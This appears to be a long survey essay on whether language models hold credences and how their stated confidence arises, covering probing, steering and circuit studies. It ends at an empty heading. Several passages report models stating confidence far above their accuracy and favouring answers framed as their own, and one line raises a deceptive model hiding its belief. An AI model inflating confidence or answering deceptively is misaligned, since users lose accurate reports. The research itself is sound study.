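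The metaphysical claim is that models plausibly have credences, or degrees of confidence, but that this is unproven. A model's reports are weak evidence of credences, because models learn to imitate people who have them. Stronger evidence would be an ability that credences explain best, such as finding a way around a simulated environment described in text. But sensitivity to patterns in language might also explain that ability. Probes can predict whether a statement is true with better than chance accuracy, but Keeling and Street point out that they could also do this if the model had desires whose strength happened to correlate with the truth. Even if the model does represent statements as true or false, it may not represent degrees of confidence in them.

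According to the epistemic claim, the standard methods might give the wrong answer even if models do have credences. A single stated figure is a random draw, so it need not match the credence. Figures from many trials might be more informative, but they depend on the sampling method as well as the temperature. Suppose the model gives "85" a probability of 0.5, "90" a probability of 0.3 and "80" a probability of 0.2. Top-p sampling, a common method, uses only the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold. With the threshold at 0.4, the model outputs 85 every time. At 0.7, it outputs 90 in three out of eight trials on average.

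Turning token probabilities into credences requires a rule. Suppose that, when asked whether Venice lies further north, a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.50, "probably" 0.20, "sure" 0.10, "no" 0.10 and irrelevant words such as "triangle" 0.10 in total. Keeling and Street consider three rules, which give very different results.

| Rule | Calculation | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| Use the probability of "yes" | 0.50 | 0.50 |
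| Add words that mean the same | 0.50 + 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Divide by the total for "yes", "no" and their synonyms | 0.60 ÷ 0.70 | 0.86 |

The third rule is essentially the formula that Hofweber and colleagues propose. Leaving out "triangle" is sensible, but the rule also leaves out "probably", which expresses an attitude to the claim just as "yes" does. There is no obvious way to include it, because the 0.20 is the probability that the model uses the word, not the degree of confidence that the word expresses.

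One response is to treat belief as a hidden quantity behind many noisy outputs, as Smolin and Wilder do. But Keeling and Street also point out that the methods are not independent, because the token probabilities determine both how often each answer comes up and which confidence figures the model is likely to state. Agreement between the methods is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements, such as a thermometer reading and a doctor's hand on the forehead.

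### Debunking arguments and quasi-belief

Keeling and Street also co-wrote *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025), a reply to more sweeping scepticism. It examines two strategies for explaining away the apparent minds of language models.

One argument for this view points to models' failures on slight variations of a task. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and his injured son is taken to a surgeon, who says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models have given this answer even when the wording made clear that the surgeon was a man. But people make similar mistakes. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many say two, forgetting that it was Noah's Ark, and nobody concludes that they cannot reason. Likewise, a model that gives an erratic confidence figure might have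 a credence and sometimes fail to express it. This defence works for isolated lapses but weakens as they become more common.

The other strategy appeals to a model's causal history, for example by saying that the model wrote "85%" only because developers trained it to predict text. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this explanation undermines the claim that the model has beliefs only if it competes with an explanation that cites beliefs, and is the better of the two. A complete account of Bob's neurons would not show that he has no beliefs about Burundi. The appeal to training is also not very informative, since it would fit an answer of 60% equally well.

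They concede that debunking may work for some reports. Models learn from many human descriptions of conscious experience, and this plausibly explains why they produce such descriptions, with no need to assume that they are conscious. Human writing is also full of phrases such as "I'm fairly sure", so a sceptic could explain confidence reports in the same way. To answer the sceptic, one would have to show that attributing a credence to the model helps to predict something other than its reports, such as which bets it accepts.

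Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that we can cautiously attribute beliefs to models in an undemanding sense, such as "F-belief", which is belief as the representationalist Jerry Fodor defines it. Human belief may involve more, but they regard F-belief as a genuine, if leaner, kind of mental state. Shanahan could perhaps accept the label, because he objects mainly to applying "belief" to simple chatbots without qualification.

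Chalmers sets the dispute aside by introducing quasi-belief, which keeps the interpretationist definition but does not offer it as a theory of real belief. Someone can therefore say that a model quasi-believes that Venice lies further north without first refuting Hattiangadi and Schoubye. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that we must eventually determine whether a model has an actual belief or only a quasi-belief. We may need to determine this to know whether a model can lie, but not to predict whether it will rely on its answer about Venice.

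Quasi-belief also changes the problem of measurement. If a credence is a hidden mental state, a model could have one that its behaviour never revealed. A quasi-credence cannot be hidden, because to have one is to be interpretable as having the credence. Researchers would still have to find out whether a single figure, such as 0.85, fits the model's behaviour.

### Whose belief it would be

If the 85% does express a belief or a quasi-belief, something must hold it. Beckmann and Butlin set out Chalmers's reasons for thinking that the model itself does not. The model is an abstract mathematical function, it does not change during a conversation, and it behaves too differently in different contexts to have one coherent set of beliefs. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because one reply may come from a computer in New York and the next from one in Texas, while a single chip may be handling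 several users' conversations at once.

A better candidate is the instance, which Chalmers calls a "virtual instance" to distinguish it from the hardware. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares it to an online shopping cart, which customers can use reliably even though no single machine contains it. Chalmers prefers the "thread", which continues even if the company switches models partway through the conversation.

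The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks there is no lasting speaker, because little more than the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also reuses the results of its earlier processing. When Llama 3 70B computes what follows the 101st token, it can draw on the previous 100 through 64,000 separate channels, each carrying 128 numbers. Birch could answer that the same model could recompute all of these numbers from the transcript. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reject his assumption that a character's mind would have to be inside a model. They think it plausible that the character is a real pattern that the user and the model sustain in their conversation by anticipating each other. If so, the character could survive a change of model.

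Beckmann and Butlin favour the virtual instance over the thread as the believer, but they also take two persona-based views seriously. The believer might be a persona within one conversation (an "instance-persona") or a persona across all the conversations in which the model adopts it (a "model-persona").

Whether a model has contradicted itself depends on which of these candidates we choose. Suppose a company sets up one model as two characters, a cautious archivist and a confident pilot. When asked how likely it is that Venice is further north than Vladivostok, the archivist says 60% and the pilot says 95%. The table gives the number of believers in this case and two variations, assuming that each conversation uses only one model.

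| What has the belief | Archivist and pilot in separate conversations | Archivist and pilot in one conversation | Archivist in two conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | one | one | one |
| The virtual instance or thread | two | one | two |
| The instance-persona | two | two | two |
| The model-persona | two | two | one |

If two believers gave the two figures, they disagree. If one believer gave both sincerely, it has either contradicted itself or changed its mind. The model cannot have changed its mind, because conversations do not alter its weights.

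The archivist should be willing to sell a user, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if Venice lies further north. The pilot should be willing to buy the same ticket for 95 cents. A user who buys from the archivist and sells to the pilot makes 35 cents whether or not Venice is further north. This is ordinary trade if the archivist and the pilot are separate believers who disagree, but if they are one believer, that believer has accepted a guaranteed loss, which is a standard sign of incoherent credences.

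The same choice affects how to interpret repeated sampling. An experimenter might ask a question in 100 fresh conversations and get the answer "Venice" in 85 of them. If the believer is the model, she has questioned one believer 100 times. If the believer is the virtual instance, she has questioned 100 believers, and the 85 matching answers don't show that any one of them is 85% sure.

One or both characters could also be only an act. Sturgeon, Africa and Black tested this with personas such as Charles Darwin in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026). They used probes to score claims that the persona would have accepted but that are now known to be false. On their scale, 0 was the model's average for false statements and 1 was its average for true ones. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 300 answers in character raised these scores by only 0.05, and the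 model defended the claims 14% of the time when challenged. A more thorough method, which included training on the character's descriptions of itself, raised the scores by 0.12, and the model defended the claims 62% of the time.

Prompting alone also changed what the model said much more than what the probes detected. If the archivist and the pilot exist only because of their prompts, they may therefore be roles played by one believer, at least one of them insincerely. This is tentative because the experiment tested truth, not degrees of confidence, and Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes might instead detect something related to truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

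More deeply trained personas more plausibly have beliefs of their own. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), researchers trained ten models only on brief reactions arising from one of six core beliefs, such as the belief that one is worthless. The models' answers moved towards that belief by 14 to 24 percentage points on every part of a psychological questionnaire that the training had not covered. Training a model to react like the archivist might similarly make it more cautious in general, including in its answers about Venice.

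## What each view predicts, and what would count as a belief inside the model

Training a model to react like the archivist might lower its stated figure for Venice and also make its bets more cautious. A dispositionalist would say that the model's credence had fallen, while an associationist would say that the question now triggered different words and choices. Someone who thinks models make judgements might say that the model now took its own fallibility into account, while a sceptic might say that it had learned a hesitant style. To choose among these explanations, an experimenter needs cases where they predict different results.

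### Four questions about the 85%

The last column of the table covers the claim that the model has no credence corresponding to its stated confidence. Other forms of scepticism predict less. For example, if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that a model's words have no literal meaning, its stated confidence could still match its bets perfectly.

| Question | Disposition | Association | Judgement | No belief |
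|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the report draw on a state present before the question? | Yes, a standing tendency to rely on Venice | It draws on a learned link, perhaps only to the type of question | Not necessarily, since the model may reach its verdict when asked | No, only on what the model has learned about wording |
| Does it predict decisions? | Yes, many kinds of decision | Where the same cues trigger both | Usually, while the verdict is still available | No better than the wording and difficulty of the question do |
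| Does it move with reasons, and not merely with repetition or pressure? | Yes, if the model has the full profile of a credence | No, it moves with cues and repetition | Yes, and a single message can be enough | It moves with the text, but not dependably with the evidence |
| Does the model know the state better than an observer could? | Not if the observer has seen enough behaviour | No, an observer who had learned the same links could do as well | It may know its verdict by reaching it, without knowing the cause | No, there is no such state to know |

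The dispositional view would be hard to defend if the model's stated confidence changed while its other behaviour stayed the same. Suppose that the model's figure rose from 60% to 95% when a user asked for a confident tone, but its bets, the lookups it paid for and its remarks about midsummer daylight did not change. The figure would then reflect only how the model was speaking. Instability across contexts would also count against a standing credence. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, report that even mild interference from the context can make models fail on factual questions they had answered with perfect consistency.

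If swapping the two latitudes in a message reversed the model's answer, that would be the hardest result to explain by association. It would be hard to explain the model's answers as judgement if it ignored the latitudes but grew more confident each time the user repeated that Venice was further north. The result may depend on how the model receives the evidence. *LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian* reports that models update almost ideally with some methods of supplying evidence and use a learned heuristic with others.

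If an internal quantity predicted the model's stated confidence, its bets and its lookups, and altering that quantity changed all three together, a sceptic who denies that the model has any credence would have to explain why.

Some results would fit two or more views. Dispositionalists and defenders of judgement both expect the model's stated confidence to match its bets in ordinary cases, and an associationist can accept the match if the same cues produce both. If a second model could predict the 85% as well as the first model could report it, the result would fit both associationism and scepticism. Dispositionalists could accept it too, because an extravert's friends may notice her extraversion before she does.

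### Why no single test decides

These overlaps would remain even if the experiments were perfect, because the views are not mutually exclusive. The woman who looked up the two latitudes might rely on Venice being further north for the rest of her life. That tendency would be a disposition based on a judgement. A model could also judge the matter afresh each time, so that its 85% confidence did not exist before the user asked.

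If a model had an internal credence of 0.6 and then stated 85%, that would therefore count against its having a standing credence of 0.85. It would not count against the model having formed a new judgement as it answered, or having learned to associate moderately hard geography questions with the number 85. To separate those two explanations, an experimenter has to change the evidence and see whether the stated figure changes accordingly. If it does, she still has to delete the figure and have the model make a later bet to find out whether the judgement lasts.

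*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) gives an example of a momentary state diverging from stored knowledge. Models took back a wrong answer only when their internal state, as they wrote, represented the answer as incorrect. This state often disagreed with what the same models knew when tested with separate factual questions. Steering it changed whether the models retracted, so it influenced their behaviour. A researcher would therefore have needed to test the momentary state to predict retractions and the stored knowledge to find out what the models knew.

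### Four criteria for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out what an internal state must do to count as belief-like. They look inside the model because the usual ways of eliciting a person's credence may not work on it. For example, an experimenter can ask a person for her probability x that a statement is true, then pay her 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it is and 1 − x² dollars if it is not. Her expected payment is highest when she announces her real credence. If her credence is 0.85, she expects 87.25 cents for announcing 0.85 and only 85 cents for announcing 1. But a model cannot receive the money, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could.

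Their four criteria are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each comes in degrees, and a state can do well on one while failing another.

The **accuracy** criterion is that the state should mostly mark true claims as true and false ones as false, on subjects where the model ought to know the answer and the researchers do know it. For credences, researchers would use a score that rewards honest probabilities, like the payment above. Accuracy is a criterion because true beliefs should help explain why models perform so well. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier that separated truths from lies with 94% accuracy, using activity from layer 12 of Llama 3 8B.

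High accuracy can be misleading, because in any usable set of test sentences many other properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that were accurate on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested the probes on negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after the probes had trained on some other negated sentences. The probes had detected a property that matched truth in the original sentences but was not coherent across negation.

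**Coherence.** The state should treat logically related claims consistently and give the same verdict when only the wording changes. A state that assigned 0.85 to "Venice lies further north than Vladivostok" and 0.6 to "Vladivostok lies further south than Venice" would fail, because these are the same claim. A method that works on two sentences should also work on combinations of them, such as the sentence that joins them with "and".

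Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of even and odd should add up to 1. Burns and colleagues used this idea to search for beliefs without labelling any sentence as true. But many states that are not beliefs are also coherent. For example, a model might represent what is true in a novel where Vladivostok lies north of Venice, and that representation could be coherent but inaccurate about the real world.

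**Uniformity** requires that researchers can read the state in the same way whatever the subject, so that a method developed on claims about cities also works on claims about numbers or people. This criterion is partly practical, because without it nobody could use the method where the right answer is unknown, which is where it would be most useful. A representation of how often people repeat a claim could be uniform across subjects and still fail the accuracy criterion, because people repeat many falsehoods.

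Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false statements in a model's activity could differ even between positive and negated statements about cities. Friedman and Duede report a later proposal by Bürger and colleagues that models have one general truth direction and another that depends on whether the sentence is negated. This could explain why the earlier probes failed. Suppose a true positive sentence scores +1 on both directions, and a true negated sentence scores +1 on the general direction and −1 on the other. A probe trained only on positive sentences might learn to add the two scores. For true negated sentences the sum would be zero, so its output would be no better than a guess.

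Under the **use** criterion, the model should rely on the state, as it would on a belief, to determine what it writes. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a model has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. It represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true and picks the umbrella. If an experimenter shifted that representation towards false and the model picked the newspaper, this would be evidence of use. The momentary state behind retractions meets this criterion, but its accuracy is doubtful because it often disagrees with the model's own knowledge.

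Whether a model uses a belief is hard to test in general because its behaviour also depends on its aims. An honest model and a deceptive one could hold the same belief and give opposite answers.

The criteria bear mainly on the dispute with sceptics. A state that met all four would be good evidence that the model tracks what is true and uses that information, but the state could be either a standing belief or a judgement formed a few tokens earlier. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how a model's beliefs should relate to one another over time. The criteria also don't require the state to produce the model's stated confidence, which might depend only on how hard the question looks.

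### Probes and steering with all four criteria

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested models against every criterion on the list. They trained linear probes on the residual stream, the main channel carrying information between a model's layers, and on single attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Large models did well on accuracy. Steering along the directions the probes found reliably changed the models' behaviour, which supports the use criterion. Coherence was only moderate. Training on diverse data produced truth directions that held across subjects. The results were particularly encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which defines a belief by the basic role it plays.

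This is the most direct evidence so far that one kind of state can meet all the criteria to some extent, and it counters the worry that probes find only correlations. But moderate coherence is a serious limitation for anyone interested in degrees of belief. A state can classify most sentences correctly even if the probabilities it yields for a claim and its negation add up to 1.3, in which case neither can be the model's credence. The result for uniformity is also qualified, because a direction found using varied examples might still fail on a subject unlike any of them.

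### Competing answers inside a model

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) focus on what beliefs do, not whether they are true. They count any representation of a candidate answer that emerges while the model responds as a belief. Their experiments test a proposed indicator of consciousness that requires an agent to form beliefs, act on them and update them by monitoring itself, but they do not claim to have tested for consciousness.

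In one task, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B read a false suggestion, reasoned in writing, and then answered a factual question. For example, one suggestion said that the illustrator George Auriol worked in London, when he worked in Paris. To measure how strongly each city figured in the reasoning, the researchers copied the model's internal activity from one position and layer into a new prompt, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". A city scored 1 if the model's continuation mentioned it and 0 otherwise. The researchers repeated this over many positions and layers and averaged the scores. If Paris averaged 0.50 and London 0.20, for example, Paris would lead by 0.30.

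When the prompt contained no suggestion, the correct answer led the wrong one by a median of 0.45 in Gemma and 0.61 in Llama. Mentioning the wrong answer in a neutral sentence, such as "London is a city", reduced the leads to 0.34 and 0.49. Asserting it as the answer had a much larger effect, so the measure picked up more than whether the wrong answer was mentioned. Llama's lead fell to 0.21, and in Gemma the wrong answer led by 0.35.

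Gemma also responded to the source of the wrong answer, which led by 0.40 when the prompt attributed it to Encyclopaedia Britannica and by 0.22 when the prompt attributed it to an anonymous Reddit post. A believer who weighed testimony would make a similar distinction. But instructions had a greater effect. The two answers were almost level when the prompt told Gemma to trust its own knowledge over the user's, and the wrong answer led by 0.49 when the prompt told Gemma to treat the user as authoritative. An instruction to defer is not evidence about where Auriol worked, so such a large response to it looks more like acceptance for practical purposes than like belief.

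To test whether these representations affected the answer, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues took internal activity that encoded the answer the model had not chosen and repeatedly added it while the model reasoned. The gap between the two answers' scores moved in the intended direction in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model, the task and the answer, compared with the 50% expected by chance. These cases counted as successes even if the model's answer stayed the same.

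The experiment is fairly good evidence that these states influence answers. It is weaker evidence that they are beliefs, because a model can represent London without representing that Auriol worked there, just as someone who denies that he worked there must still think of London. Averaging over the whole trace reduces the effect of passing mentions, but an associationist would still expect a model to favour "London" after an experimenter had repeatedly added London to its internal activity.

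Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also tested whether the models could report these states. They showed each model 30 questions labelled 1, 2 or 3 according to how strongly an answer was present in its internal activity, but didn't explain the labels. The model then predicted the labels for other questions. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. The models were right 42% to 54% of the time on factual questions. On a harder task about pronouns, Gemma was right 39% to 43% of the time and Llama did no better than chance. When the researchers inserted activity encoding the wrong answer into the factual questions, without changing the wording, Gemma predicted that this answer was strongly present 47% of the time, up from 17%. So Gemma's labels depended partly on its internal activity, but they might reflect what Gemma took the question to contain rather than how strongly it believed the answer.

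### Information that a model does not use

A probe is a separate program, and it may extract information that the model itself doesn't use. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) stresses that probing is correlational. A probe might read a credence of 0.6 in Venice from the model's activity, while the 85% came from a process that didn't use that credence.

Researchers have found states that can be read from inside a model but do not reliably change its output when steered. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026), probes could read a state labelled "audience expertise", but steering it did not change what the model wrote, although steering along other directions had the predicted effects. *Representation Without Control* (2026) describes a similar case involving numbers. People often gamble differently after a loss on paper than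 after one they have actually taken. Gemma represented this difference, and the representation generalised to new prompts, but steering it did not reliably change the risks Gemma took. The study's preferred explanation is that defaults, instructions and numbers in the prompt had more influence on the output. A stated confidence is also a number, so a model could represent its uncertainty well and still state a figure that depended on other things.

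A successful steering experiment also needs controls, because pushing a network in any direction can disrupt it. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) tested a model on stories about where a character thinks an object is. When a direction associated with false beliefs was added to stories in which the character's belief was true, the model was correct 64% of the time, compared with 86% for a random direction of the same size and 78% for one derived from shuffled labels. The false-belief direction had the largest effect, but some of the damage evidently came from disturbance alone. It also lowered the average probability of the right answer from 0.90 to 0.63 on simple location questions that had nothing to do with beliefs.

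A probe can also miss information that the model contains. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), researchers used probes to read DeepSeek-R1's answers to multiple-choice questions from its internal activity. A linear probe was right only 32% of the time, but a probe that could combine activity from many tokens reached 88%. To check that the second probe was not solving the questions itself, they trained an identical one on random labels, and it scored 28%.

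### Why internal evidence needs behaviour

Better controls would still leave some questions open about what a state is. Friedman and Duede point out that researchers have to choose which concept to look for. In the Othello model, for example, researchers get very different results if they classify the squares as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

Friedman and Duede support their case with an example from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish sense their surroundings with an electric field, which they adjust when another fish's field interferes. Researchers first studied this system with signals that covered the whole fish. They realised only after watching fish catch prey that such broad signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produce narrow ones. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

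Full access to a model's internals, which Goldstein and Levinstein emphasise, does not tell researchers what to look for. Even Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use depends on behaviour, because an experimenter who alters an internal state has to know what a believer would then do differently. To find the state behind the 85%, she could begin by varying the penalty for being wrong while keeping the evidence about Venice the same. A state that changed with the penalty would be a poor candidate for the belief, even if it accurately separated true sentences from false ones.

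## How a model computes the confidence it states

Suppose a model answers "Venice" and the user then asks how sure it is. The model might assess its answer only at that point, going back over the question and the answer to arrive at 85%. Or it might have assessed the answer as it finished writing it, and now only need to state the result. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) call the first possibility just-in-time computation and the second cached retrieval (a cache stores results for later use).

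They also ask what the assessment draws on, using a distinction from research on human and animal decisions. First-order confidence comes directly from the signal that produced the decision. In a language model, that signal would be the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so the model would report low confidence if "Venice" only narrowly beat "Vladivostok". Second-order confidence comes from a separate evaluation of the decision, which may use partly different information. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, compare the two kinds of confidence to recall and recognition. Someone who can't recall an actor's name may still recognise that the name she has just suggested is wrong.

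When a model assesses its confidence is a separate question from what it bases the assessment on. It could store its token probabilities for later, or it could make a separate evaluation only when asked.

### Tracing the evaluation in Gemma

The main experiments used trivia questions and Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 62 layers. The prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer and a line break, then an instruction to choose one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without any reasoning. A model that was 85% sure of its answer would choose "Highly likely", the class for 80% to 90%. The prompt ended with a colon, and the model's next token was the start of the class name.

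The line break matters because a language model's internal activity at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. At the line-break token, the model has processed the question and the answer but not the request for a rating. If the activity there affects the rating, the model must have begun to assess the answer before it processed the request.

Kumaran and colleagues first tested this by steering. Using only questions that Gemma had answered correctly, they averaged its activity over 25 answers it had rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average over 25 it had rated "No chance". Adding this difference to the activity at the newline raised the model's ratings of other answers, and subtracting it lowered them. The effect was largest in layers 21 to 25. Steering also worked at the final colon, where the model outputs its confidence, but the effect peaked later, in layers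 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token just after the newline or at the token just before the answer, where the model had computed the probabilities for the answer's first word. The lack of effect before the answer counts against a first-order account.

Steering shows that changing the activity at the newline can alter the rating, but the rating might not normally depend on that activity. To test this, the researchers used patching, which removes information and then restores part of it. They replaced the input codes for the answer with averages from other trials, which removed the information about what the model had answered. Ratings that had been high fell to the lowest class. Restoring the original activity at the newline, in layer 25 alone, recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring activity at the next token recovered none. Restoring activity at the final colon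 in late layers recovered nearly all of it, but this is less informative because that activity directly produces the rating.

The activity at the newline might have encoded only the answer itself, such as "Venice". To rule this out, Kumaran and colleagues swapped newline activity between trials. For example, if Gemma was very confident of Venice but doubted its answer to a question about an opera, inserting the newline activity from the opera question would make it less confident of Venice, even though the text about Venice was unchanged. Swaps between answers with different confidence ratings lowered high ratings and raised low ones, and they changed the ratings more than swaps between answers with similar ratings did.

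Finally, the researchers blocked attention between particular tokens to trace how information about confidence moves through the model. They used a much shorter prompt, which asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking the final colon from attending directly to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did. Blocking it from attending to the newline changed about 21%, with the largest effect in layers 30 to 36. Blocking the newline from attending to the answer changed about 20%, with the effect earlier, in layers 22 to 28. Information about confidence therefore seems to pass from the answer to the newline, and then to the final colon, where the model gives its rating.

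Kumaran and colleagues say that these results rule out just-in-time computation, which is reasonable for the short prompt. But the original prompt had over a hundred tokens between the newline and the final colon, and blocking the direct route between them had no effect. When the researchers stopped every later token from drawing on the answer, 70% of ratings changed. When they let only the newline draw on it, 40% changed. The newline evidently carries a good part of the information, but other tokens must also draw on the answer directly, including some that come after the request. Kumaran and colleagues regard cached retrieval as the dominant route, but not the only one.

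### What the evaluation contains

To test whether stated confidence was first-order, the researchers tried to predict it from six measures of the answer's token probabilities: the average, lowest, highest, variance, and the values for the first and last tokens. Together these explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence across answers. The model's activity at the newline explained a further 38%. So stated confidence draws on much more than these probabilities, as a second-order account predicts.

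A first-order theorist could reply that the six measures are poor indicators of how strongly the model favours an answer, because they also depend on how the answer is worded. A fairer measure, which the comparison did not include, would be to sample many answers, group them by meaning and see how often they agree.

The extra 38% is also not necessarily extra knowledge about whether the answer is right. Gemma's average token probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75, slightly better than the 0.71 for its stated confidence. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, removed from several models' stated confidence whatever it shared with their token probabilities. What remained had almost no relation to correctness, but it still helped predict whether the model would later stand by its answer. The separate evaluation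 may therefore reflect how ready the model is to commit to its answer more than how likely the answer is to be right.

### Detecting one's own errors

A model that evaluates its answers separately from producing them should sometimes reject one. Kumaran, Patraucean and their colleagues argue that a purely first-order system, which judges an answer only by the signal that produced it, could never do so if it always gives its most probable answer, because that signal would rank the answer above every alternative. This claim is too strong. The most probable of many candidates might have a probability of only 30%, and a system with access to that figure could conclude that its answer was probably wrong. A better test is whether anything beyond token probabilities predicts which answers a model will reject.

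Gemma answered 7,227 trivia questions and got 75.5% of them right. The researchers then showed it each answer and asked whether it was correct. Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Among the wrong answers, token probabilities predicted Gemma's own verdict no better than chance (AUROC 0.48). Stated confidence predicted it much better (0.74), and a probe on the model's activity at the newline did better still (0.96). This suggests that a confidence rating conveys only part of the evaluation behind it.

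Gemma then answered each question a second time, which raised its accuracy to 79.2%. When it changed a wrong answer, the new answer was right about a third of the time. Its stated confidence barely predicted which changes would succeed (AUROC 0.52), and the newline activity was only slightly better (0.61). But when the researchers planted wrong answers that the model had not given, the newline activity predicted successful corrections with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.86. Kumaran and colleagues infer that the evaluation includes some information about the right answer.

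Two findings indicate that Gemma's evaluation at the newline depends on the answer as well as the question. If it depended only on how hard the question looked, "Venice" and "Vladivostok" would receive the same rating as answers to the same question. The researchers trained another probe to estimate whether Gemma could reliably answer each question, and the direction it used was almost unrelated to the one that predicted whether Gemma would accept its answer. Gemma also distinguished planted wrong answers from right ones more easily when the wrong answers had nothing to do with the question than when they were plausible.

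The model keeps this evaluation in more than one place. After the researchers corrupted the answer, restoring the newline activity brought back about 74% of Gemma's ability to detect errors. But removing that activity from an otherwise intact run had no effect, because the last token of the answer carried much of the same information. The newline is useful to researchers mainly because its activity is easier to separate from the content of the answer.

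### Beyond one model and one prompt

The main findings also held when Gemma gave its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, when it answered mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and in a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma's ratings were also moderately stable, correlating at 0.63 when the researchers asked about the same questions and answers in two different prompts.

Most of these experiments prevented the model from reasoning in writing, so the researchers also tested Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters. Patching and swapping at the newline gave similar results, but removing the newline activity had no effect. Probes predicted the eventual confidence rating more accurately as the reasoning trace went on, and most accurately from its last token. In a reasoning model, the evaluation may build up along the trace, and the newline may be just one of the places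 that store it. Magistral and Gemma are much smaller than the leading models, which may work differently.

*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) challenges the idea that a model's stated confidence reflects an evaluation of its reasoning. In models that handle both images and text, stated confidence fell modestly as researchers hid up to 75% of the reasoning trace, then rose again when they hid all of it. If the models had been checking their reasoning, hiding all of it should have reduced their confidence most. This result is compatible with the findings on Gemma, where the crucial information came from the answer. A model could assess how well "Venice" fits the question without checking the latitudes in its trace.

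Kumaran and colleagues did not test what happens when a user tells the model to sound confident. If a model playing the boastful tour guide states 100%, the instruction may have changed the model's evaluation at the newline, or only how the model reports it. Swapping or patching at the two positions could distinguish these cases.

### Why stated confidence is too high

A model's internal evaluation is of little use to a user if the confidence it states distorts that evaluation. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that the average stated confidence of five models was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their average token-probability confidence.

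In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of this inflation in two models with about 3 billion parameters each. Each model answered factual questions and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers replaced wrong answers in the text with the right ones and studied the cases where this made the model less confident. By comparing the model's activity on the two versions, they traced the inflated ratings to a small circuit (a set of connected components that together produce a behaviour), mostly in the middle and late layers. About 3,000 of the more than 500,000 connections could reproduce most of the effect, and removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of the models' preference for high ratings over low ones. Largely the same components were responsible on different sets of questions.

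Steering against this circuit reduced one model's calibration error from 0.57 to 0.02 on a set of questions about well-known and obscure subjects. This is good evidence that the circuit raises stated confidence, but not that the corrected ratings separate right answers from wrong ones any better.

Zhao and colleagues also tested what the circuit responds to. They replaced a model's wrong answers with the truth, a plausible error or something unrelated. For example, when a model said that Henry Feilden, a politician, was an architect, they replaced "architect" with "politician", "priest" or "board game". On their scale, which compares the model's preference for high and low ratings, confidence fell by an average of 8.5 for the truth, 7.7 for plausible errors and 8.7 for unrelated answers. They conclude that the circuit makes a model confident in the answer it has given, whether or not it is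 true.

Some of this is compatible with an honest mistake. Somebody who believed that Feilden was an architect would also be less confident that he was a politician or a priest. But she would surely think "board game" much less likely than "politician", and the circuit hardly distinguished them. Gemma 3 27B did distinguish between plausible and unrelated answers when it checked for errors, so larger models may be better at evaluating answers. The difference may also come from how Zhao and colleagues chose their cases. They excluded cases where the right answer made the model more confident, and they found an entirely different set of leading components in those excluded cases.

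Models also give higher confidence to multiple-choice answers presented as their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports an experiment in which models rated all four options for each question. Since only one option can be right, the ratings should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the totals averaged about 135% to 243% when the answers came from the user, and 198% to 315% when the text presented them as the model's own. The ratings therefore cannot all be coherent credences. A model that gave Venice 85% as its own answer might give Vladivostok nearly as much if the text presented Vladivostok as its answer instead.

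### Separate signals for accuracy and confidence

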